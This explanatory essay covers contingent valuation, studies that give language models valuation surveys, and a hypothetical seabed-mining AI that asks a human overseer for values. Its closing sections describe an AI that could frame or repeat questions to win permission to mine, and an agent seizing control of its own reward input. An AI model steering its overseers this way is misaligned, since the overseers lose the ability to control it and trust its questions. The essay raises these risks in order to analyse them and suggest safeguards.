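
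### How governments use the values

Governments use contingent valuation mostly for cost-benefit analysis rather than lawsuits. In the United States, a 1993 executive order requires such an analysis for any regulation with an expected annual effect above $100 million, and a 1996 law explicitly allows the Environmental Protection Agency to measure the benefits of cleaner drinking water by willingness to pay. The agency used contingent valuation for its 1994 estimate of the benefits of the Clean Water Act. Britain has had official guidance on the method since 2002. Elsewhere, researchers have used it to study river pollution in China and vaccination in Africa. Analysts also reuse old results. Carson reported in 2012 that almost 60 percent of the estimates in a large international database maintained by Canada's environment ministry came from contingent valuation surveys.

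In January 2025 a presidential order withdrew the White House's 2023 guidance on regulatory analysis and restored the 2003 version, known as Circular A-4. Under the restored version, agencies can use survey values, including passive-use values, but should check them with both internal and external scope tests.

Courts have hardly used the method for passive-use losses, even though the fight over oil spills made it famous. Exxon settled before any judge ruled on the Alaska estimate. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the State of Florida and the federal government each commissioned a survey, but according to Whitehead neither played a part in the litigation. The BP-funded book ends with a legal opinion that courts should not accept such surveys for damages because there is no precedent.

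## Language models given valuation surveys

When someone asks a chatbot whether a river clean-up is worth the tax, nobody can check the answer against a true value. Economists have had the same problem with people's answers for decades. Researchers and companies also increasingly replace survey respondents with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) propose judging these models by their validity and reliability, as economists judge surveys. They tried this with a survey that Kling had earlier helped to run on people, so they could compare the models' answers with human ones.

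### The survey that people answered

Vossler, Dolph and colleagues surveyed 2,000 households in the upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins about cleaner rivers and lakes for *Valuing improvements in the ecological integrity of local and regional waters* (2023). They described water quality on a scale from Level 1, a natural state, to Level 6, extreme degradation. A graphic artist drew each level to show which species live in the water and whether people can swim, fish or boat there. The households also saw maps of the water before and after each policy. They then voted in several simulated referendums on a yearly tax that would last five years. The tax ranged from $20 to $750, according to Barncard's *Clearer picture of watershed quality helps people put dollar values on improvements* (2023). According to Grow's *Pristine Waterways* (2025), people read on their ballots that the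 results might inform public policy.

The average household would pay $316 a year to improve its home watershed by one level, and $165 for the same improvement in a distant watershed. It would pay $300 for the same improvement across the whole study region, which includes the home watershed and is about 25 times as large. The $16 difference between home and region could easily be due to chance, so households seem to have valued the two about equally. This is consistent with theory, because the rest of the region may add no value once the home watershed is clean. But it is odd that the same households would pay $165 for one distant watershed by itself.

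People did respond to area when the watersheds were closer to home. The project's final report, EPA's *Valuing Water Quality Improvements in Midwestern Ecosystems*, gives a value of about $150 for a one-level improvement in the small watershed around the home, and over $315 for the larger watershed that contains it. In a related experiment, the researchers gave some respondents an extra script to discourage untruthful answers. Values rose with area only among people who received the script, and the increase was plausible. So people's indifference to the wider region may partly reflect how they are briefed in a survey.

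### Six models as household advisers

Alexander and Kling gave the survey's text to three models from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5) and three from OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Terra). They left out the published name of the water-quality scale, which might have helped a model recall the study. Each model had to advise a household of four with a stated income, and could reason freely before ending with a yes or no vote.

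The nine policies combined three improvements with three areas. The first improvement raised all the water in the area by one level, the second brought any water worse than Level 3 up to Level 3, and the third brought any water worse than Level 2 up to Level 2. The three areas were the household's own watershed, a distant watershed of the same size, and the whole region. Each policy was presented at ten taxes, from $20 to $3,000 a year, and at incomes of $35,000, $75,000 and $200,000. Each model voted ten times on every combination, for a total of 16,200 votes, of which two were unusable. Each vote was independent of the others, so the scope tests were external, like those that people often fail.

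Economic theory predicts that support for a policy should fall as the tax rises, and that the policy's value should rise with income. The Level 2 policy delivers everything the Level 3 policy does and more, so it should be worth at least as much. By the same reasoning, the region should be worth at least as much as the home watershed inside it. Alexander and Kling also expected a distant watershed to be worth less than the home one.

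They chose the role of adviser because it changes what a failure means. A person who offers less for the region than for one part of it may have trouble thinking about large areas. But an adviser who puts a lower price on a policy that includes everything in another and more has given the client bad advice. This argument is convincing for nested policies but less so for distance, since a household could have good reasons to care more about a river far away, although the models had no information suggesting that this household did.

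For each policy, Alexander and Kling took the model's value to be the lowest tax at which fewer than half of its ten votes were yes. If at least half were still yes at $3,000, they knew only that the value was above $3,000. They did not score comparisons in which both values were above that limit.

In the first round, which covered the home and distant watersheds at an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its votes. These included votes for a tax of $3,000 a year, or $15,000 over five years, for the smallest improvement to distant water. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87 percent of the time at $3,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the size of the tax for the distant watershed but voted yes at almost any price for the household's own. Only the two newest models gave sensible answers throughout. At $3,000, Claude Sonnet 5 never voted yes and GPT-5.6 Terra did so 8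 percent of the time.

The models did better on the other tests, partly because a model that always votes yes can't be scored. They valued the Level 2 policy below the Level 3 policy in only one case, and that difference was within the noise. They valued the distant watershed below the home one in all 33 scored comparisons, and their valuations did not fall with income in any of 69 comparisons. The region comparisons had more failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region below the home watershed in five of eight comparisons, though with only ten votes at each tax amount, most of these failures could be chance. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every comparison that Alexander and Kling could score.

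Haiku's flat line may be misleading. When Alexander and Kling asked the older models for the highest tax worth paying for a household earning $100,000, Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, which is inconsistent with its votes for a $3,000 tax at a lower income. Some models favour an answer because of its wording or position, and Alexander and Kling did not test whether reversing yes and no changed the votes. Haiku's dollar answers were also unstable, as they were 2.8 times as high when it could reason first.

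### Coherent values, several times too high

Alexander and Kling also fitted a logit curve to the votes, which gives a finer estimate than the ten tax levels. The table shows the human means beside the results for the two newest models at an income of $75,000, about the average in the human sample.

| Policy | People | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home watershed, up one level | $316 | $1,155 | $1,623 |
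| Home watershed, at least Level 3 | $217 | $1,220 | $1,184 |
| Home watershed, at least Level 2 | $492 | $1,808 | over $3,000 |
| Distant watershed, up one level | $165 | $462 | $925 |
| Distant watershed, at least Level 3 | $95 | $485 | $541 |
| Distant watershed, at least Level 2 | $225 | $651 | $801 |
| Whole region, up one level | $300 | $1,463 | $2,066 |
| Whole region, at least Level 3 | $207 | $1,058 | $1,747 |
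| Whole region, at least Level 2 | $463 | $1,753 | over $3,000 |

On average, Claude Sonnet 5's values are about four times the human ones, and GPT-5.6 Terra's are about six times. Some of the gap may come from the design, because people voted on taxes of at most $750, and people who hear larger sums tend to offer more. The human answers are not true values either. But the models had only the household's size and income to go on, which gives an adviser little reason to assume that the household cares four times as much about water as the average one. At a tax of $1,000, Claude Sonnet 5 would tend to recommend the one-level improvement to households that would, on average, pay less than a third of that.

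The models also responded too strongly to income. When income rose from $35,000 to $75,000, their stated WTP rose by a factor of about two to five, whereas in human surveys WTP usually rises by a smaller percentage than income. Both models still passed the income test, because it checks only the direction of the effect.

Alexander and Kling stress that the tests can show whether a model's answers are coherent, but not whether they are correct. A model could pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as offering a fixed share of income and reducing it for distance. It may also have learned what the tests require, since its training text may include the economists' papers.

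In the table, Claude Sonnet 5 valued the region less than the home watershed in two of the three pairs. It still passed because two values that fall between the same taxes count as equal, and the reversals are small enough that they could be chance. Even for the one-level improvement, where both models valued the region more, 25 times the area raised the value by only 27 percent, a scope elasticity of about 0.07, which is almost as low as in McFadden's wilderness survey.

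Distance explains part of this, because most of the additional water is far from home. But Claude Sonnet 5 valued one distant watershed at $462 by itself, and the entire rest of the region at only $308 when added to the home watershed. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures are $925 and $443. These estimates are imprecise, and someone might care very little about more clean water after the first watershed. Still, the pattern is a milder form of the one in the human answers, and both models passed the tests despite showing it.

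The study covers one survey about one good. Alexander and Kling accessed the two newest models through names that may refer to different versions over time, and some of the votes they compared were collected a week apart, so the models may have changed in between. Votes collected on the same days, at the lowest income, led to the same conclusion about the region. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since, so the results are better evidence about how to test a model than about what current models would recommend.

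### A hotel room with a better description

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) is a similar study of a private good. Three models each made 240 choices between hotel rooms in Hong Kong on a traveller's behalf. The rooms differed in price, view, floor, cancellation terms and a few extras. The researchers calculated each feature's value from its weight relative to the price, as in the coral surveys.

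They then added two sentences to the description of the harbour view, about famous people's boats and sunsets over the water. The value of the view almost doubled for Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro and rose more than fourfold for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3. When they cut breakfast and evening cocktails from the description of the hotel's club, the value of club access fell by almost half in all three models.

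Some response to such changes is reasonable. A traveller who reads about the sunsets has learned something about the room, and one who doesn't know that the club serves breakfast may well pay less for it. No human group read the longer and shorter versions, so the study can't show whether the models overreacted. Its results still indicate that whoever writes the description greatly influences the value, as Reusens and colleagues warn about hotels that want to attract these assistants.

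Information about the traveller had even larger effects. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini-3.1-Pro's implied value for club access was HK$92,562 a night, although no room on offer cost more than HK$3,200. The figure is so high because price hardly affected the model's choices, as with the people who ignored the cost of protecting coral. When the traveller was a student on a tight budget, the model always chose the cheaper room. In the human study that Reusens and colleagues used for comparison, business travellers would pay HK$513 for the club and leisure travellers HK$411.

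Valuations also differ between models. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six older models how much compensation a user should accept for various discomforts. The price of an hour's wait ranged from €0.20 to €11.09. One model, Mixtral, refused every offer up to €1,000 for a painful shock, much like a person with a protected value, yet accepted less than 10 cents for an hour of hunger. Some models turned down money for waiting no time at all, explaining that the offer was suspicious.

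### Outcomes seen alone and together

People value things differently when they see them side by side, and models apparently do too. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had models rate how it would feel to win or lose sums from £0.20 to £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They fitted curves in which the rating is proportional to the sum raised to a power, ρ. If ρ is 1, doubling the sum doubles the rating, and if ρ is near 0, the sum hardly affects the rating.

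When each sum appeared in its own prompt, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37 for all nine of the main models. Marks and Vollberg also ran two of them, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, in other conditions. With one sum per prompt, their ρ was roughly 0.16 to 0.20, so doubling the sum raised the rating by only 12 to 15 percent. When their earlier ratings were in the context, ρ rose to between 0.34 and 0.56. When all the sums appeared in one list, ρ was between 0.87 and 0.98, and the ratings rose almost linearly with the sum. A version about share prices gave the same pattern.

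Rating a whole list in one answer may also encourage a model to spread its ratings evenly. But the ratings also became more linear when the models gave them one at a time with the earlier ones in view, so the format is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Marks and Vollberg conclude that the models construct a value when asked, as many psychologists believe people do, instead of retrieving a fixed one. The models rated feelings about small sums, not the value of public goods, and the comparison comes from only two models. If the result holds more widely, a model that gives proportional values to a list of oil spills may still ignore the size of a spill that it sees alone.

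### Predicting an answer instead of asking for it

A language model that stands in for a survey respondent has to predict the person's answer, including any mistakes that an adviser should avoid. For some familiar goods, the predictions are fairly close to people's answers. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-3.5's values for laptop storage and memory were 64 to 90 percent of people's.

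Predicting individuals is harder. *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar, 2025) tested models on a survey in which 561 people in the UK chose among heating systems, renovations and ownership plans. The best model predicted 77 percent of the choices, which the researchers considered too few for practical use. The person's own earlier choices helped most, so even this result depended on having already asked that person similar questions.

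A model given only a person's characteristics tends to produce a stereotype. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares 14,000 real Europeans with synthetic respondents built from their characteristics. Across 15 attitude questions, the real people's answers differed in nearly ten independent ways, and the synthetic answers in about five. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) found that 19 of 31 models gave greener answers than the average German on both of its measures of environmental attitudes. The models' answers also shifted to match the outlook of the kind of person the user claimed to be. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares models with a simple table of how people with the same characteristics usually answer, which a useful predictor ought to beat.

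None of this shows how a predictor should treat an anomaly in people's answers. Suppose one model predicts that households would pay $316 for their home watershed and $300 for the whole region, and another predicts $316 and $450. The $300 prediction matches the survey, but a strict reading of the region test would fail it and pass the $450 prediction. Choosing between the models by coherence alone would therefore favor the one that predicts people's answers less accurately.

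Choosing the model that matches the survey isn't always right either. People may have overlooked the wider region because of how the survey briefed them, as the experiment with the extra script suggests. If so, the $300 prediction reproduces a flaw in the questionnaire, and $450 might be closer to what the same people would say after a better briefing. Researchers would have to give people that briefing and ask them to find out.

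They would also need human answers to improve the predictor. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites work in which unadjusted GPT models often got people's willingness to pay wrong, sometimes even its sign. In that work, further training on human choices about the same category of product recovered the sign and the rough size. No such choices exist for a good that nobody has yet surveyed, such as Norway's cold-water corals before the workshops.

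## AI systems that ask an overseer about a new value question

An AI system with no survey answers to learn from can ask a person instead. Some AI safety researchers recommend, as a general rule, that an AI hand a decision to a trusted human whenever it is unsure. This helps only if the human has an answer. An overseer, the person whose judgment the AI asks for or tries to predict, may know as little about a newly discovered ecosystem as most Norwegians knew about cold-water coral. Hardly any published work connects this problem with contingent valuation, so the seabed example below and the checks based on it are untested proposals.

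### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that tries to maximise a numerical reward. It starts with a large collection of models of how the world responds to its actions, and gives more weight to those that predict well. Before acting, it selects the most probable models until their combined weight reaches a fixed share β of the total, such as 95 percent. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

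An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor who can choose an action for it. At each step the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, according to their weights, and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It defers to the mentor if that reward exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if its own estimate is zero.

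Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove a result about events that have never happened, including disasters that the designers did not foresee. If the agent's models are able to represent the event, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w.

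Here w is the starting weight of a model that matches the real world until the event happens and gives no reward afterwards. Until then, this model fits the evidence as well as the true model does, so a sufficiently cautious agent can't rule it out. If w is 0.001 and β is 0.99999, the probability is at least 99 percent. The mentor may still cause the event.

Later work keeps the mentor but changes the agent. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the agent tries only to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent that must also earn reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent. They assume "local generalization", meaning the agent can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones, but less reliably as the similarity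 decreases. Under this and some standard assumptions, the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both fall to zero.

All three papers represent the mentor as a policy, a rule that gives an action, or the probabilities of several actions, for every situation. The mentor may choose badly but always has an answer. The agent decides only whether to ask, so it can't influence the answer through its wording. This assumption about the mentor is close to what Fischhoff called the philosophy of articulated values. It seems reasonable for a surgeon supervising a surgical robot, but much less so for someone deciding what an unfamiliar ecosystem is worth.

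### One patch or a hundred

Suppose an AI that runs a seabed mine finds a hundred patches of an ecosystem that nobody has seen before. It asks its overseer how many tonnes of ore the mine should give up to spare them. The overseer responds to quantity about as weakly as people did in the bird study, so would give up 80 tonnes for one patch and 88 for all hundred.

If the AI asks about each of the hundred patches as though it were the only one, the overseer answers 80 tonnes each time, and the AI concludes that the ecosystem is worth 8,000 tonnes. If it asks once about all of them, it concludes that the ecosystem is worth 88 tonnes. If sparing a patch means giving up 20 tonnes of ore, and so 2,000 tonnes for all of them, the AI will spare every patch when it asks about them separately, because 80 is more than 20, but mine every patch when it asks about them together, because 88 is less than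 2,000. The framing changes the decision in this way whenever sparing a patch means giving up between 0.88 and 80 tonnes.

The AI could also ask about the patches in groups. If the overseer's answers have a scope elasticity of about 0.02 throughout, the totals are as follows.

| Patches in each question | Number of questions | Answer to each (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 8,000 |
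| 10 | 10 | 83.9 | 839 |
| 25 | 4 | 85.5 | 342 |
| 50 | 2 | 86.7 | 173 |
| 100 | 1 | 88 | 88 |

If sparing each patch means giving up 20 tonnes, the AI will spare the patches only if it asks about four or fewer at a time. Whoever frames the questions therefore sets the value, perhaps without meaning to. For example, a programmer who divided the map into squares to help the machines navigate might have determined whether the ecosystem was spared.

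An overseer with consistent values could also give these two answers. Someone who only cares that the ecosystem survives somewhere might value the first patch at 80 tonnes and the other 99 together at 8 tonnes. The total of 8,000 tonnes would then be the AI's mistake, because it never told the overseer that other patches were already safe.

The AI can't avoid the problem by asking which action to take instead of asking for a number of tonnes. If its machines reach one patch at a time, it will ask about one patch at a time, and local generalization would let it apply the first answer to the other 99. Cohen and Hutter's mentor can consider everything that has happened so far, and might start to allow mining after sparing forty patches. But their agent asks less and less often, so it might not learn that the mentor's answer has changed.

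The result about unprecedented events would help at first, since nobody has destroyed a patch before. Once the mentor has allowed the mine to destroy one, the result no longer covers destroying another, unless it is the last one, because destroying the last patch would still be unprecedented.

### Whether human feedback records a preference

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so an AI may have no existing preference to discover. In their three-stage model, people first evaluate the options by separate standards, which for the seabed might be the rarity of the ecosystem and the usefulness of the ore. They then try to weigh these evaluations against each other, and finally they decide. If the second stage fails, an overseer can be left with a "preferential gap", neither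 preferring one option nor finding the two equally good, and so have no number of tonnes to report.

Most AI training assumes that a preference exists. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's responses, and developers train the model to produce responses that people would rate highly. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the standard approach assumes that each response has a fixed probability of being preferred to another, and treats disagreement between raters as noise. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute.

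Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for signs that raters lacked stable preferences in two sets of human feedback. In one, they found 44 cases where a person rated the same response to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. The researchers judged that the person had no real opinion in 25 of the 44 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. Because these cases were selected for inconsistency, the proportions don't describe human feedback in general.

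In the other set, people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts said the same thing in different words, 16.7 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. This figure comes from only three pairs of prompts, and some raters may have seen real differences between them. For four other pairs, the researchers had decided in advance which prompt was more harmful. Only 7.9 percent of the paired ratings scored the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points. As in contingent valuation, people were better at ranking things than at giving them stable numbers.

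Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6 percent of the prompts, because the more consistent raters tended to give higher harm scores. Their consistency doesn't show that they were right, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Consistency is also a weak test for the mine's overseer. An overseer who says "80 tonnes" every day, however the AI words the question, would pass Ghafouri and colleagues' tests of repetition and wording. To find out whether the answer ignores scope, the AI would have to change the number of patches.

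### Order, extrapolation and refusal

Each of the three problems in contingent valuation corresponds to a mistake the mining AI could make. With embedding, the overseer's answer depends on what else the AI asks about and in what order. An overseer who has just agreed to reroute a pipeline around a reef may offer less for the new ecosystem than one who hears about the ecosystem first. The lower offer is not necessarily an error, but under standard theory the total for the reef and the ecosystem should not depend on the order.

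The AI could check this by asking two groups of overseers in opposite orders, telling each group that the first item is already secured and paid for. If one group's offers add up to 70 tonnes and the other's to 105, the AI should discard both groups' figures for separate items and instead show the overseers complete plans side by side, with the cost of each, and let them choose what belongs on the list.

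Insensitivity to scope becomes a problem when the AI extrapolates from one answer. The AI could check for it by telling an overseer that the mine has already given up 80 tonnes to spare one patch, then asking how much it should give up for the other 99. This is a small-scale version of the adding-up test. An answer near 8 tonnes would suggest that further patches are worth little to the overseer. An answer near 80 would mean that the AI can trust neither the 88 nor the 8,000. The AI should ask someone who has not yet valued all hundred patches, because anyone who has could just subtract 80 from their earlier answer.

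If the answers fail this test, the AI should stop multiplying them. It could instead describe the actual choice at several quantities side by side, for example that sparing ten patches means giving up 200 tonnes and sparing all hundred means giving up 2,000. It should leave the patches alone in the meantime, because it can't undo the mining. Even if the answers pass, it should ask again before applying them to many more patches than the overseer considered.

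The third mistake is to treat a refusal as a zero or as missing data. If the overseer won't name a figure, an AI that records a zero will mine the patches, and one that drops the answer will fill the gap with something else, such as earlier decisions about ordinary mud. Researchers sometimes drop such answers from human feedback. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) excluded every comparison that people had labelled "can't tell". That may do little harm when people are comparing routes in a simple game and have answered most of the questions, but an AI that has asked one overseer one question is left with no feedback on it if it drops the refusal.

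A refusal can come from anything from a belief in absolute rights to confusion, so the AI should ask for the reason. It should also offer answers that do not involve tonnes of ore, such as banning mining on the patches, restoring similar seabed elsewhere, or letting someone else decide. It could make one of two plans slightly better to distinguish a preferential gap from indifference. An indifferent person will then choose the improved plan, while a person with a gap may still be unable to choose.

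If the overseer still refuses, the AI should conclude that it has no permission to mine the patches, and pass the question and a record of the refusal to someone with the authority to decide. The drawback is that a bored or distracted overseer could stop the mine as effectively as one with a deep objection. The rule seems acceptable when it briefly delays an action that would do permanent damage, but not for every minor question the AI might ask.

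### Questions that change the answer

Checks like these depend on the AI being able to ask a question without creating the answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how much a question's wording changes people's answers. They taught everyone the scoring rules of a game in which a vehicle makes deliveries, then showed them pairs of routes. They asked some people which route they preferred, others which had "better immediate outcomes", and others which reflected "better decision-making".

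With nine people in each group, asking about immediate outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift towards routes that collected more points. Asking about decision-making produced no significant shift towards routes closer to the best possible play. In a version of the game that involved chance, the researchers asked which route people would "prefer to start with", hoping to direct attention to the vehicle's final position as well as the points it collected. The only significant effect was an unintended shift towards the routes that showed better decisions.

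Displaying a number had a clearer effect. In a larger experiment, with about 40 people in each group, one group saw how many points each route had collected and the other saw how far it fell short of the best play. Both groups' answers moved significantly towards the measure they saw, although nobody had told them to use it. By analogy, a mining AI that displays the lost ore next to every question, but no measure of damage to the seabed, could well get answers that favour mining.

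The researchers see this influence as useful, because a learning algorithm relies on an assumption about how people form their answers and learns more accurately when people answer that way. That makes sense in a game whose scoring rules everyone knows, but there are no such rules for valuing the seabed. A designer who trains overseers to answer in a certain way is therefore also deciding what they should care about.

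Another approach is to help people think before they answer. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that shows people examples of an AI agent's behaviour and asks for their criticisms. A language model then guesses which features they are judging by, suggests others they might consider, and asks them to respond. People who change their minds can judge the examples again. Afterwards the system asks about the example it is least sure of and uses the whole conversation to predict the person's judgments.

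In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent was behaving respectfully in a game about picking apples. The system's predictions had a balanced accuracy of 68 percent, compared with 59 percent for a version without the reflective conversation (guessing would give 50 percent). In the second study, nine people decided what a driverless car should do in moral dilemmas, and the accuracies were 65 percent with the conversation and 53 percent without it. Seven of the 21 people in the first study and one of the nine in the second went back to revise their judgments.

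Blair and colleagues take this as evidence that reflection helps people communicate what they value. But interviews showed that the system's suggestions had also changed what some people meant by respect. Everyone judged the test examples after the conversation, so the system may have predicted their judgments better partly because it had supplied some of their criteria. Researchers could test this by asking a separate group to judge the same examples without the conversation. A difference between the groups would show that the conversation had changed people's judgments, but not whether it had improved them.

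Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that asking about preferences helps to form them. They propose that designers govern how AI systems change preferences instead of treating preferences as a fixed target. People should endorse the changes on reflection, the changes should be well supported by evidence, and limits should prevent manipulation. The paper offers a theoretical framework and reports no experiments.

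In the seabed case, the AI could apply their standard by telling the overseer about the other framing. An overseer who learns that separate questions would have produced 8,000 tonnes and still stands by 88 has endorsed that answer more fully than one who never found out. This would not settle every case, because the explanation is also a framing, and an overseer may endorse whichever answer the AI explains better. An AI that manages how preferences change may also have more power over its overseer than one that only asks questions.

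### How an overseer differs from a survey sample

An overseer has some advantages over a survey respondent. The AI can return with the same question a week later, and time to think has changed people's survey answers. The overseer can also ask questions, such as how long the patches would take to recover or whether the ore exists elsewhere. That should reduce misunderstandings, but only if the AI answers accurately. An overseer who depends on the AI for every fact about the seabed can't easily check its answers.

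An AI could also abuse repeated questions. Suppose an overseer's answers vary from day to day and one in five would permit mining. If the answers are independent, an AI that asks up to ten times and stops at the first permission has an 89 percent chance of getting it. Even an honest AI may misread a repeated answer. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. An overseer's second answer may therefore match the first because of the effect of having given it, rather than because of a value the overseer already held.

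Averaging the answers of 400 survey respondents reduces random error to one-twentieth of that in a single answer, so one overseer's figure depends far more on mood and chance. But averaging doesn't remove errors that people share. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, point out that more data does not correct the tendency to agree, to favour the first or last option, or to skip sensitive questions. The same is true of insensitivity to scope, since the bird study's figures were already averages. A panel of overseers would make the mine's answers steadier but wouldn't make them vary with the number of patches.

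Averaging can also hide disagreement. In Blair and colleagues' study of respect, a model trained on everyone's judgments did no better than chance (48 percent), while separate models for each person reached 59 percent. In the driving study, where people agreed more, the shared model reached 77 percent and the separate models 79 percent. An AI with several overseers should therefore check whether they agree before combining their answers.

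The overseer's answer clearly has consequences, while many survey respondents doubt that theirs will. But respondents consider giving up their own money, whereas the overseer gives up ore that belongs to the mine's owners. An overseer who bears none of the cost may give up too much ore to protect the seabed, and one whose bonus depends on output may give up too little.

The most worrying difference is that the AI may gain from the answer. If its reward depends on ore, it does better by asking once about all hundred patches, and it can do so without saying anything false. Survey sponsors such as Exxon and the State of Alaska also had interests, but their opponents could read the questionnaire, criticise it and run another version. An AI could tailor each question to one person, using everything it has learned from their earlier answers, and nobody else might ever see the question.

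Cohen and Hutter consider a cruder form of this danger, in which an agent takes control of the keyboard where a human enters its reward. They argue informally that a pessimistic agent would not try this, because its reward might depend on the humans being satisfied, and in that worst case it would get very little. They say the argument needs more rigour before anyone relies on it. Pessimism also gives less protection against biased questions, because an overseer who has answered "88 tonnes" may be satisfied when the AI mines the patches. A more direct safeguard would be to let someone with no stake in the ore choose the wording, order and grouping of the questions, and to keep a record of every question and answer, including those the AI did not use.
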